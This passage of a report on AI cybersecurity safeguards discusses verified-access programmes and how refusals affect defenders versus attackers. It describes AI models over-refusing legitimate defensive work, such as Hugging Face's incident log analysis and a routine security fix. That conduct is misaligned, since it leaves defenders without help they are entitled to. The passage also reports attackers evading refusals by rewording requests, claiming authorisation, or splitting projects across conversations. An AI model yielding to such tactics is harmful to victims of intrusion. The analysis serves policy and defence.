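However, the framework estimates only how often legitimate users make a request. To judge whether blocking is worthwhile, a provider also needs to know what proportion of similar requests come from attackers, because a request that is common among defenders could be even more common among attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of malicious use later.

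Even so, five ratings can separate requests that a topic ban would lump together. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. Both fall under the same category in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. They rate the Windows request low-risk, apprentice-level and quite common, since administrators often need startup scripts. They rate the Cisco request medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices have weaker intruder detection.

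So far, people have done all the rating, and they sometimes disagree. For instance, the experts could not agree whether extracting data from the file that stores a Windows network's password records requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues leave automatic rating to later work, so the false refusal rate of a filter built on the framework is unknown.

### Harmful projects in innocent parts

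An attacker can get around a content rule by splitting a project across conversations, so that each answer contributes only a small part. They might ask for a scan in one conversation, a test that triggers a software flaw in another, and a list of servers running that software in a third. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case where safeguards on individual requests were not enough.

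They admit that their framework can miss an attack spread across several requests, because it rates each request separately. Even with more accurate ratings, the provider could catch such an attack only by examining requests together, which means storing them and knowing which ones came from the same person.

Agents make this problem more pressing because they can carry out many steps on their own. At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jones and colleagues presented a framework for agents working on web-based attacks. It gives criteria for refusal, categories of tasks that agents should refuse, and a method for testing whether they do, including when someone tries to get round their refusals.

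Irregular's framework helps an organisation decide which requests a model should refuse, taking the benefit to defenders into account, but Linder and colleagues have not tested how well any model follows one of their policies. Jones and colleagues did test models, focusing on harmful requests. Agents can also find out whose system they are about to act on, which the wording of a request may not reveal. Irregular's framework gives the same ratings whether the model explains how to do something or does it, although Linder and colleagues suggest rating the two separately in future.

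Jones and colleagues report in their abstract that six of the eight frontier models they tested never refused to look for vulnerabilities in real systems. Three models refused every request in their tests described earlier, which used practice servers at real organisations' addresses, so the two results probably cover different tasks or sets of models. The six models can't have been making permission a condition of their help, and an agent that never refuses is as useful to an intruder as to a system's owner.

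### Identity

A user who has shown a passport and named an employer has more to lose by misusing a model, and the provider can link that user's requests over time. Few criminals would want to go through such a check, so passing it is much stronger evidence of a legitimate purpose than a purpose stated in the prompt.

However, the check establishes only who opened the account. A thief may be using it, or an employee may have turned against the company. The check also doesn't show that the user has permission to attack a particular system. When in-house red teams apply for offensive access, Anthropic therefore requires them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is another statement of purpose, but verification helps deter false ones because a named company could lose its access.

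OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access, but they still consider a request's content and stated purpose. The user's identity determines their access tier, the content of the request determines whether that tier allows it, and a stated plan to do harm is grounds for refusal in any tier.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to its strongest cyber model, Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since made the programme part of Daybreak, its range of security products.

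| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, checking repairs | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
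| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None, but longer than Red Team |

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. To make their account harder to steal, they must also protect it with a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't qualify. Users who stop meeting the requirements can lose their access. Organisations go through a separate review of their security work and intended uses.

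The effect of approval depends on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access. Red access also includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialised for security. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval.

Blue makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own August test of advanced cyber tasks, the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. OpenAI chose tasks beyond what Blue is meant for, so the 2% is weak evidence of how Blue handles malware analysis or incident response. But a researcher who needs to find out whether a new flaw is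 exploitable gains very little from Blue.

Some limits remain in every tier. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not use Daybreak to serve customers unless they join a separate partner programme. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse some particularly risky requests, such as finding weak points in live production systems.

Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a user's data. An organisation that doesn't want OpenAI to store its requests has to arrange zero data retention separately.

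### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", so many security professionals need approval to use Claude for their jobs. All three of the programme's tiers include the Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet.

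Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company Persona runs these checks, and Anthropic may store a template of the user's face, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. Organisations supply their registration number and describe their security work. They must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

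Red Team Access requires more evidence. Organisations must run background checks and use devices they control. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such credentials needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

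No tier allows mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion or physical damage. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because they might pass on the model's abilities or use them for other purposes.

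Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It can then look for projects split across several requests, which filters that check one request at a time miss. But members also hand over sensitive material, such as unpublished flaws in a company's product. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work.

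### Refusals after approval

Defenders continued to complain as these programmes grew. A brief from the news service OODA Loop, *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, describes vetted access and strict guardrails as obstacles to legitimate defenders as well as researchers. Such reports establish that the problem exists, but neither company publishes what share of approved users' requests it still blocks.

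OpenAI's help pages provide some of the best evidence of inconsistent answers. Approved users may still face system-level blocks and refusals from the model, for instance when a request is too ambiguous. The setting that reduces refusals is off by default. With GPT-6.1 Terra, an organisation approved for Red that selects Daybreak gets fewer refusals through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but standard safeguards through another. The same user could therefore get different answers to the same request.

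OpenAI also withdrew Blue from some individual users by mistake, because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised, but those users had to reapply with no guarantee of success. Support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

The companies reply that some mistakes are inevitable and that they are working to reduce them. Before the October expansion, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to reject some eligible people and to block some approved users' legitimate work, and it offered an appeal form for both. OpenAI asks users to report clearly defensive requests that it has blocked. Both companies advise users to check their account first, because approval for one organisation or project doesn't carry over to another.

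### Small teams and independent researchers

Individuals can join the lower tiers, but neither company lets them apply for the more permissive ones. An independent researcher with Blue gets no reduction in refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A student under 18 can't join Daybreak, even if she competes in cyber-defence contests. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

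Others could apply for approval but don't want to. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, November 2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. He objected to waiting several business days, showing a passport and giving up control of his data with no guarantee of approval. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw.

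His complaint about data is too sweeping because some organisations are exempt, although a small company is unlikely to be. If his account is accurate, the blocked repair was routine work that Anthropic allows on its public models. Blocking it would then be a false refusal, and an engineer shouldn't need verified access for such work.

Verification could even make matters worse for people who remain outside it. Suppose 200,000 dual-use requests include 100 from attackers, or 0.05%. If a missed attack again costs a thousand times as much as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is about 0.1%, so the provider answers everyone. Now suppose that 80% of the defenders' requests, but only 1% of the attackers', come from verified accounts:

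verified: 1 attack in 159,921 requests ≈ 0.0006%
unverified: 99 attacks in 40,079 requests ≈ 0.25%

The harmful share of unverified requests is now above the threshold, so by its own reasoning the provider should block all 40,079 of them, including 39,980 harmless ones that it used to answer. These figures are invented, but the unverified group becomes riskier whenever defenders are more likely than attackers to get verified. A provider can limit the damage by also improving its public filters, as Anthropic has done with Fable.

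Both companies have tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved partners can build its cyber models into their products and services, so a small business could benefit without applying itself. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September 2026 to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These measures make the models cheaper to use but don't open the higher tiers to individuals.

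Anthropic's broader defence is that it can't yet safely offer everyone the same access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos. It called making safeguards both strong and precise "a major challenge".

### Approval in an emergency

An organisation that discovers an intruder may need help within minutes. If it hasn't already joined Anthropic's programme, the target turnaround for Defense Access, the tier that covers incident response, is two days. OpenAI gives no target and says only that timing depends on its review and setup process. Neither company's help pages mention an emergency route.

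Hiring a security firm doesn't necessarily avoid the delay. To use Claude's verified access for a client, the firm needs its own membership and then approval for client work, which takes about another week. If an organisation already using Red Team Access through Anthropic's developer console adds staff during an incident and exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people.

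Applicants for Red Team Access can use Defense Access while they wait, if they qualify for it. No public account seems to document an attack made worse by late approval, so the waiting times are evidence of a risk rather than of actual harm.

Organisations can avoid most of the delay by applying before they need access. Those with a security team have an obvious reason to do so, but a small firm may not learn that the programme exists until a model refuses to help it during an attack. The security blog AppSec Santa (2026) describes a block of this kind, in which Claude Code refused to discuss a worm that targeted Claude Code itself and showed a notice linking to the verification programme.

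## What refusals cost defenders, and whether attackers gain

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When the company's security team tried to use hosted models to investigate, the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face describes the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a server that processes uploads. From there it collected credentials (passwords and keys) for other systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise. Investigators then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

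Hugging Face's team first sent this material, which was full of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of command-and-control channels, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

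Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own test agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

The disclosure did not name the models that refused, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic counts such work as benign for Fable 5, so at least Fable's blocks look like false refusals. Yet in the same month, Fable 5 rarely refused Kassianik and colleagues' questions about staged intrusions. The results may differ because their agents searched the logs for particular answers, while Hugging Face submitted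 attack commands in bulk. If so, tests with staged incidents may understate how often models refuse during real ones.

*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) describes a less urgent case from soon afterwards, when Ng asked two programming agents to check his team's open-source software for security flaws. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible attacks and then stopped. Claude Code, running Fable 5, proposed switching to a weaker model. GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, finished the review. Ng could see no security benefit in refusing to find flaws in a user's own code. But the code was public, so an attacker could have requested the same review. Anthropic deliberately blocks many such requests on Fable 5.

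### The argument that safeguards favour attackers

Many people drew a broader conclusion from the Hugging Face case than Hugging Face did. Their argument runs:

1. Defenders depend on hosted models that refuse some of their work.
2. Attackers do not, because they can use models without these limits.
3. Refusals cost defenders time, and time matters during an attack.
4. Safeguards on hosted models therefore favour attackers.

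Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, makes the strongest case that refusals burden defenders but not attackers. It uses the term "safety penalty" for the friction caused when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of security work. When a model refuses, the analyst has to do the job by hand. Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, or strip the safety training out of one that does.

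Talos accepts that tolerating refusals from hosted models used to be worthwhile, because those models were far better than the alternatives. In its view, open-weight models have now closed most of that gap, while the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards than earlier ones. Defenders who use hosted models therefore face more refusals for a smaller advantage in quality.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to get them. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Ng campaigns for them, but neither fact makes their accounts of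 the refusals less credible.

### How far defenders depend on models that refuse

Hugging Face and Ng's team both found another model and completed their work. Talos replies that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models at short notice. This is a fair point about a small company or a school, but a weaker one about a bank with its own engineers.

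It is also hard to reconcile with Talos's other claim. Forlini describes GLM-5.2 as on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that open-weight models are nearly as good as hosted ones. If so, most defenders are stuck with refusals because they have nowhere to run open-weight models, not because those models are poor. They can partly solve that problem with money and preparation. Defenders with verified access are also less constrained by refusals. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether its accounts had such access, which might have prevented some of the blocks.

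### Attackers on hosted models

Attackers' choice of tools fits poorly with the claim that they have escaped safeguards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported in August 2026 that hackers of all skill levels were using "mostly closed AI models". The evidence came from another team at Cisco Talos, which had collected prompt histories that attackers accidentally exposed on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini.

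People mainly use these programs with hosted models, so the collection probably under-represents attackers who run their own models. But it shows that many attackers use hosted models, where the provider's safeguards could stop them.

The safeguards often didn't stop attackers. Talos found that attackers rarely needed anything sophisticated and that just claiming to have permission was frequently enough. A second set of logs supports this. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, describes more than 1,000 agent sessions recovered from a server that an attacker had taken over. He had breached at least 14 companies. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked him nine times and GPT-5.2-Codex once, but he got past these blocks by rewording the request and stressing that the work was authorised.

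By contrast, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were using Claude to build a program for sorting through the attacker's sessions. The researchers don't say how many requests they made, so their refusal rate can't be compared with the attacker's. Even so, the incident suggests a better version of the asymmetry argument, in which attackers do face safeguards but get around them more easily than defenders do. An attacker expects refusals and has practice rewording requests, while an honest analyst may take a refusal as final.

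The same logs are a reason for caution about this version, because they record one attacker using two models that were at least a generation old by June and predate the much stricter filters Anthropic put around Fable 5. The researchers who found the logs did not want more blocking. One of them, a professional reverse engineer, argued that a stricter model would mostly add false refusals, because even humans may not be able to tell authorised attacks from criminal ones.

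Some attackers value hosted models enough to steal access to them. Talos found signs that criminals were using compromised company accounts instead of paying for their own computing. In October 2026 an intruder broke into a service run by OpenCode, the maker of a popular AI programming agent. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that the intruder may have obtained customers' keys for all three companies' models.

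OpenCode said that the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users and linked it to a "large-scale distillation attack", an attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. Poireault mentions no refusals during the response, so this isn't a second case like Hugging Face's. The breach is relevant because a stolen key carries the access level of its account, so a thief who takes one from a vetted security team could get fewer refusals than an ordinary customer.

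The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence that criminals escape safeguards, even though it inspired much of the argument. The attacking agents faced fewer restrictions because OpenAI had disabled safeguards for a test. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, they would also have detected a criminal who tried the same thing through an ordinary OpenAI account. But this is the company's own judgement after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't guarantee stopping it in time.

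### What a refusal costs in time

Talos states that the move to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not report a delay. The company compared hours of AI-assisted analysis with days of work by hand, which measures the time saved by using AI rather than any time lost to refusals.

How much a refusal harms a defender depends on what the defender can do next. In an invented example, an investigation takes 4 hours with a capable model and 24 working hours by hand, and the team wastes 1 hour on blocked requests before giving up on the hosted model.

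local model ready: 1 + 4 = 5 hours
local model needs 8 hours to set up: 1 + 8 + 4 = 13 hours
no other model: 1 + 24 = 25 hours

The same refusals could delay a team by 1, 9 or 21 hours, depending on its resources. Hugging Face's delay was probably close to 1 hour, because it had the hardware and the skills. A hospital with two network administrators would lose close to 21 hours.

How much a delay matters also varies. An agent that works through the night can reach new machines while defenders are still trying to get a chat model to help. Delangue told Forlini that Hugging Face believed it had caught the attack before any human joined in, and that this had made it easier to defeat. For Ng's code review, a delay of a few hours would rarely matter unless someone was already exploiting a flaw.

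No organisation appears to have published how many hours it has lost to refusals. Talos advises security managers to audit their refusal rate, but a team that works around refusals immediately can have the same rate as one that loses a day to them. Managers would learn more by also recording how long each blocked task took to finish and what the team used instead.

### Whether refusals stop attacks

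Talos's prompt histories contain several cases in which a refusal made an attacker's work harder. One Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a hosted model to look for weaknesses in Telegram apps. He then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly and in at least one case copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. The refusals delayed him but did not protect the victims. The delay also contradicts Talos's claim that attackers bear none of the safety penalty.

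Another attacker was building a tool to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic program. By then, he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. After that, he had to argue with the model for each repair. He was a weak programmer who couldn't easily fix the tool himself, so the late refusals may have hindered him more than they would have hindered an expert.

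A third set of conversations came from people who said they were bug bounty hunters. When one asked for tests of a company's systems, the model required proof of permission and refused to change data on a live service. In other conversations, the model helped once the user repeated that the work was for a bug bounty programme. Some of these users may have been honest beginners, in which case requiring proof burdened defenders.

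These examples show that refusals can delay attackers, but not how many attacks refusals prevent. Talos and OALABS studied people who left evidence of an attack. Someone who gave up after a model refused to help would leave no stolen data and probably no exposed server, so these studies would miss the attacks that refusals prevented.

It is also unclear which attackers safeguards affect most. Talos found that novices could build malicious tools but struggled to achieve much with them, while experts gained a great deal. This suggests that refusing a novice may prevent less damage than expected. But Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the OALABS attacker often gave vague instructions and let Claude research targets and write exploit code. Refusals that held might have prevented a lot of damage in his case.

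Newer safeguards seem to hold better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) describes simple attempts to get round the safeguards on Z.ai's next model. The attempts succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they don't claim that Claude's safeguards would stop every other method.

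Fasano and colleagues' findings also weaken the case for refusing. They judge that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore download GLM-5.3 instead. The refusal protects a victim only if the attacker lacks the skill or equipment to use that model, or needs something that only the best hosted models can do. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too.

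By this standard, the refusals Hugging Face encountered are among the hardest to justify. An attacker gains little from an explanation of a log of his own past actions. He would gain much more from a model that wrote him a new exploit for a flaw that no open-weight model can exploit. The asymmetry argument is therefore more convincing against blocks on log analysis than against safeguards in general.

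### Measuring the net effect

If safeguards slow both sides, they favour attackers only if they slow defenders more. Recovered logs and defenders' complaints cannot establish whether they do, but a controlled exercise could. Researchers would assign red and blue teams to models with or without safeguards, run many rounds on identical practice networks and compare the damage. Let D(a, d) be the average damage, where a is 1 if the attackers' hosted model has safeguards and 0 if not, and d is defined in the same way for the defenders' model.

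effect of safeguards on both sides = D(1, 1) − D(0, 0)

A positive result would mean that safeguards help attackers overall. In the asymmetry argument, this conclusion follows from the assumptions that safeguards slow defenders, so D(0, 1) is greater than D(0, 0), and that they don't affect attackers, so D(1, 1) equals D(0, 1).

Suppose attackers capture 10 machines on average when neither side has safeguards and 13 when only the defenders do. If safeguards on both sides bring the average to 11, they slow the attackers but still leave them better off than with no safeguards. If the average falls to 8, the defenders gain despite their own refusals. Showing that attackers also meet refusals is therefore not enough to show that defenders benefit. Verified access aims for D(1, 0), in which only attackers face the full safeguards, and this should result in fewer captures than either outcome.

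The attackers in such an exercise would have to be free to switch to an open-weight model, as real attackers are; otherwise the exercise would exaggerate the benefit of safeguards. Even then, it would miss people whom refusals discourage from attacking at all. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

Changes to real safeguards could also provide evidence. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber filter in July 2026 and loosened its successors' filters in September and November. A company that keeps records of its investigations could check whether the investigations slowed down and then sped up again, though its staff and the models were also changing during that time. To study attackers, a provider could trace whether the users of flagged accounts gave up, reworded the request or closed the account, but it couldn't follow anyone who moved to a local model.

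Providers can detect misuse on hosted models that would go unseen on local ones, a benefit that refusal counts don't include. In September 2025, Anthropic's monitoring picked up suspicious activity that turned out to be the state-sponsored espionage campaign mentioned earlier. The attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty targets and succeeded against a small number, and the model's refusals had not kept them from using it. A policy that drives attackers to local models removes the provider's chance to detect them.

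### Preparing for a refusal

While the debate over refusals continues, defenders have ways to keep working when a hosted model refuses. Talos compares several, and defenders can also arrange access in advance.

| Preparation | Main cost | Main risk | Where the attack data go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested local model | Graphics processors and specialist staff | Nobody maintains it, or it proves too weak | Nowhere outside |
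| Open-weight model on rented servers | Rental fees | Unfiltered capacity runs out | To the server company |
| Automatic rerouting after a refusal | A gateway and a smaller backup model | The two models handle the same request differently | To the hosted provider first |
| Access arranged in advance | Identity checks and paperwork | Some refusals remain, or the provider withdraws access | To the hosted provider |
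| Shared model for a sector | Joint funding and management | Every member needs it at once | To the shared service |

A local model gives a defender the most control. It also keeps sensitive material in-house, which matters because an attack log can contain working passwords. Running GLM-5.2 locally kept the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's machines during the analysis, but some of the log had presumably already gone to outside providers in the blocked requests, so a team gets the full benefit only if it starts with the local model.

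The drawbacks of running a model in-house are cost and expertise. Talos warns that buying graphics processors can take months and that most security teams have nobody who can run such a system. It also claims that a team with its own model avoids safety refusals, which is too strong, because an open-weight model keeps its safety training and can still refuse. A sensible test would give the model the complete log of an old incident and check whether it answers and gets the sequence of events right.

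Chinese models could also contain backdoors, hidden flaws that someone could exploit later. Sherman (2026) accepts this risk in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* but opposes a general ban, because it would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. Running a model locally stops ordinary data sharing but doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the team should limit what the model can reach on its network.

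Renting servers for an open-weight model removes most of the hardware work, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, according to Talos, and a shared service may apply its own filters. A team that plans to rent during an emergency could face the refusals it wanted to avoid.

With automatic rerouting, a gateway sends each request to the hosted model, checks whether the reply is a refusal and, if so, passes the request to a backup that the team controls. This is inexpensive and lets the team keep using the stronger hosted model for everyday work. But the gateway can miss vague answers and deflections, as refusal tests do. The hosted provider also receives every request first, so rerouting isn't suitable for logs full of live credentials.

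The gateway's record of refusals may also be useful to defenders. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, from October 2026, describes a technique called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery, in which defenders investigate a model's refusal as a possible sign of a security problem.

Verified access requires little beyond an application and no new equipment, which makes it the easiest preparation for a small team. However, the provider still controls access, and anyone who lost it through a mistake like OpenAI's with Daybreak Blue might discover this only during an attack. A team that relies on verified access should therefore log in and try a realistic task from time to time.

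Talos's most speculative proposal is that organizations in an industry pay for a shared model. Hospitals and electricity companies already exchange warnings about attacks through sector groups, and such a group could employ specialists that its small members can't afford. The members would first have to agree on who may use the model and for what. They would also need enough capacity for every member to use it at once, in case an attack hits all of them together.
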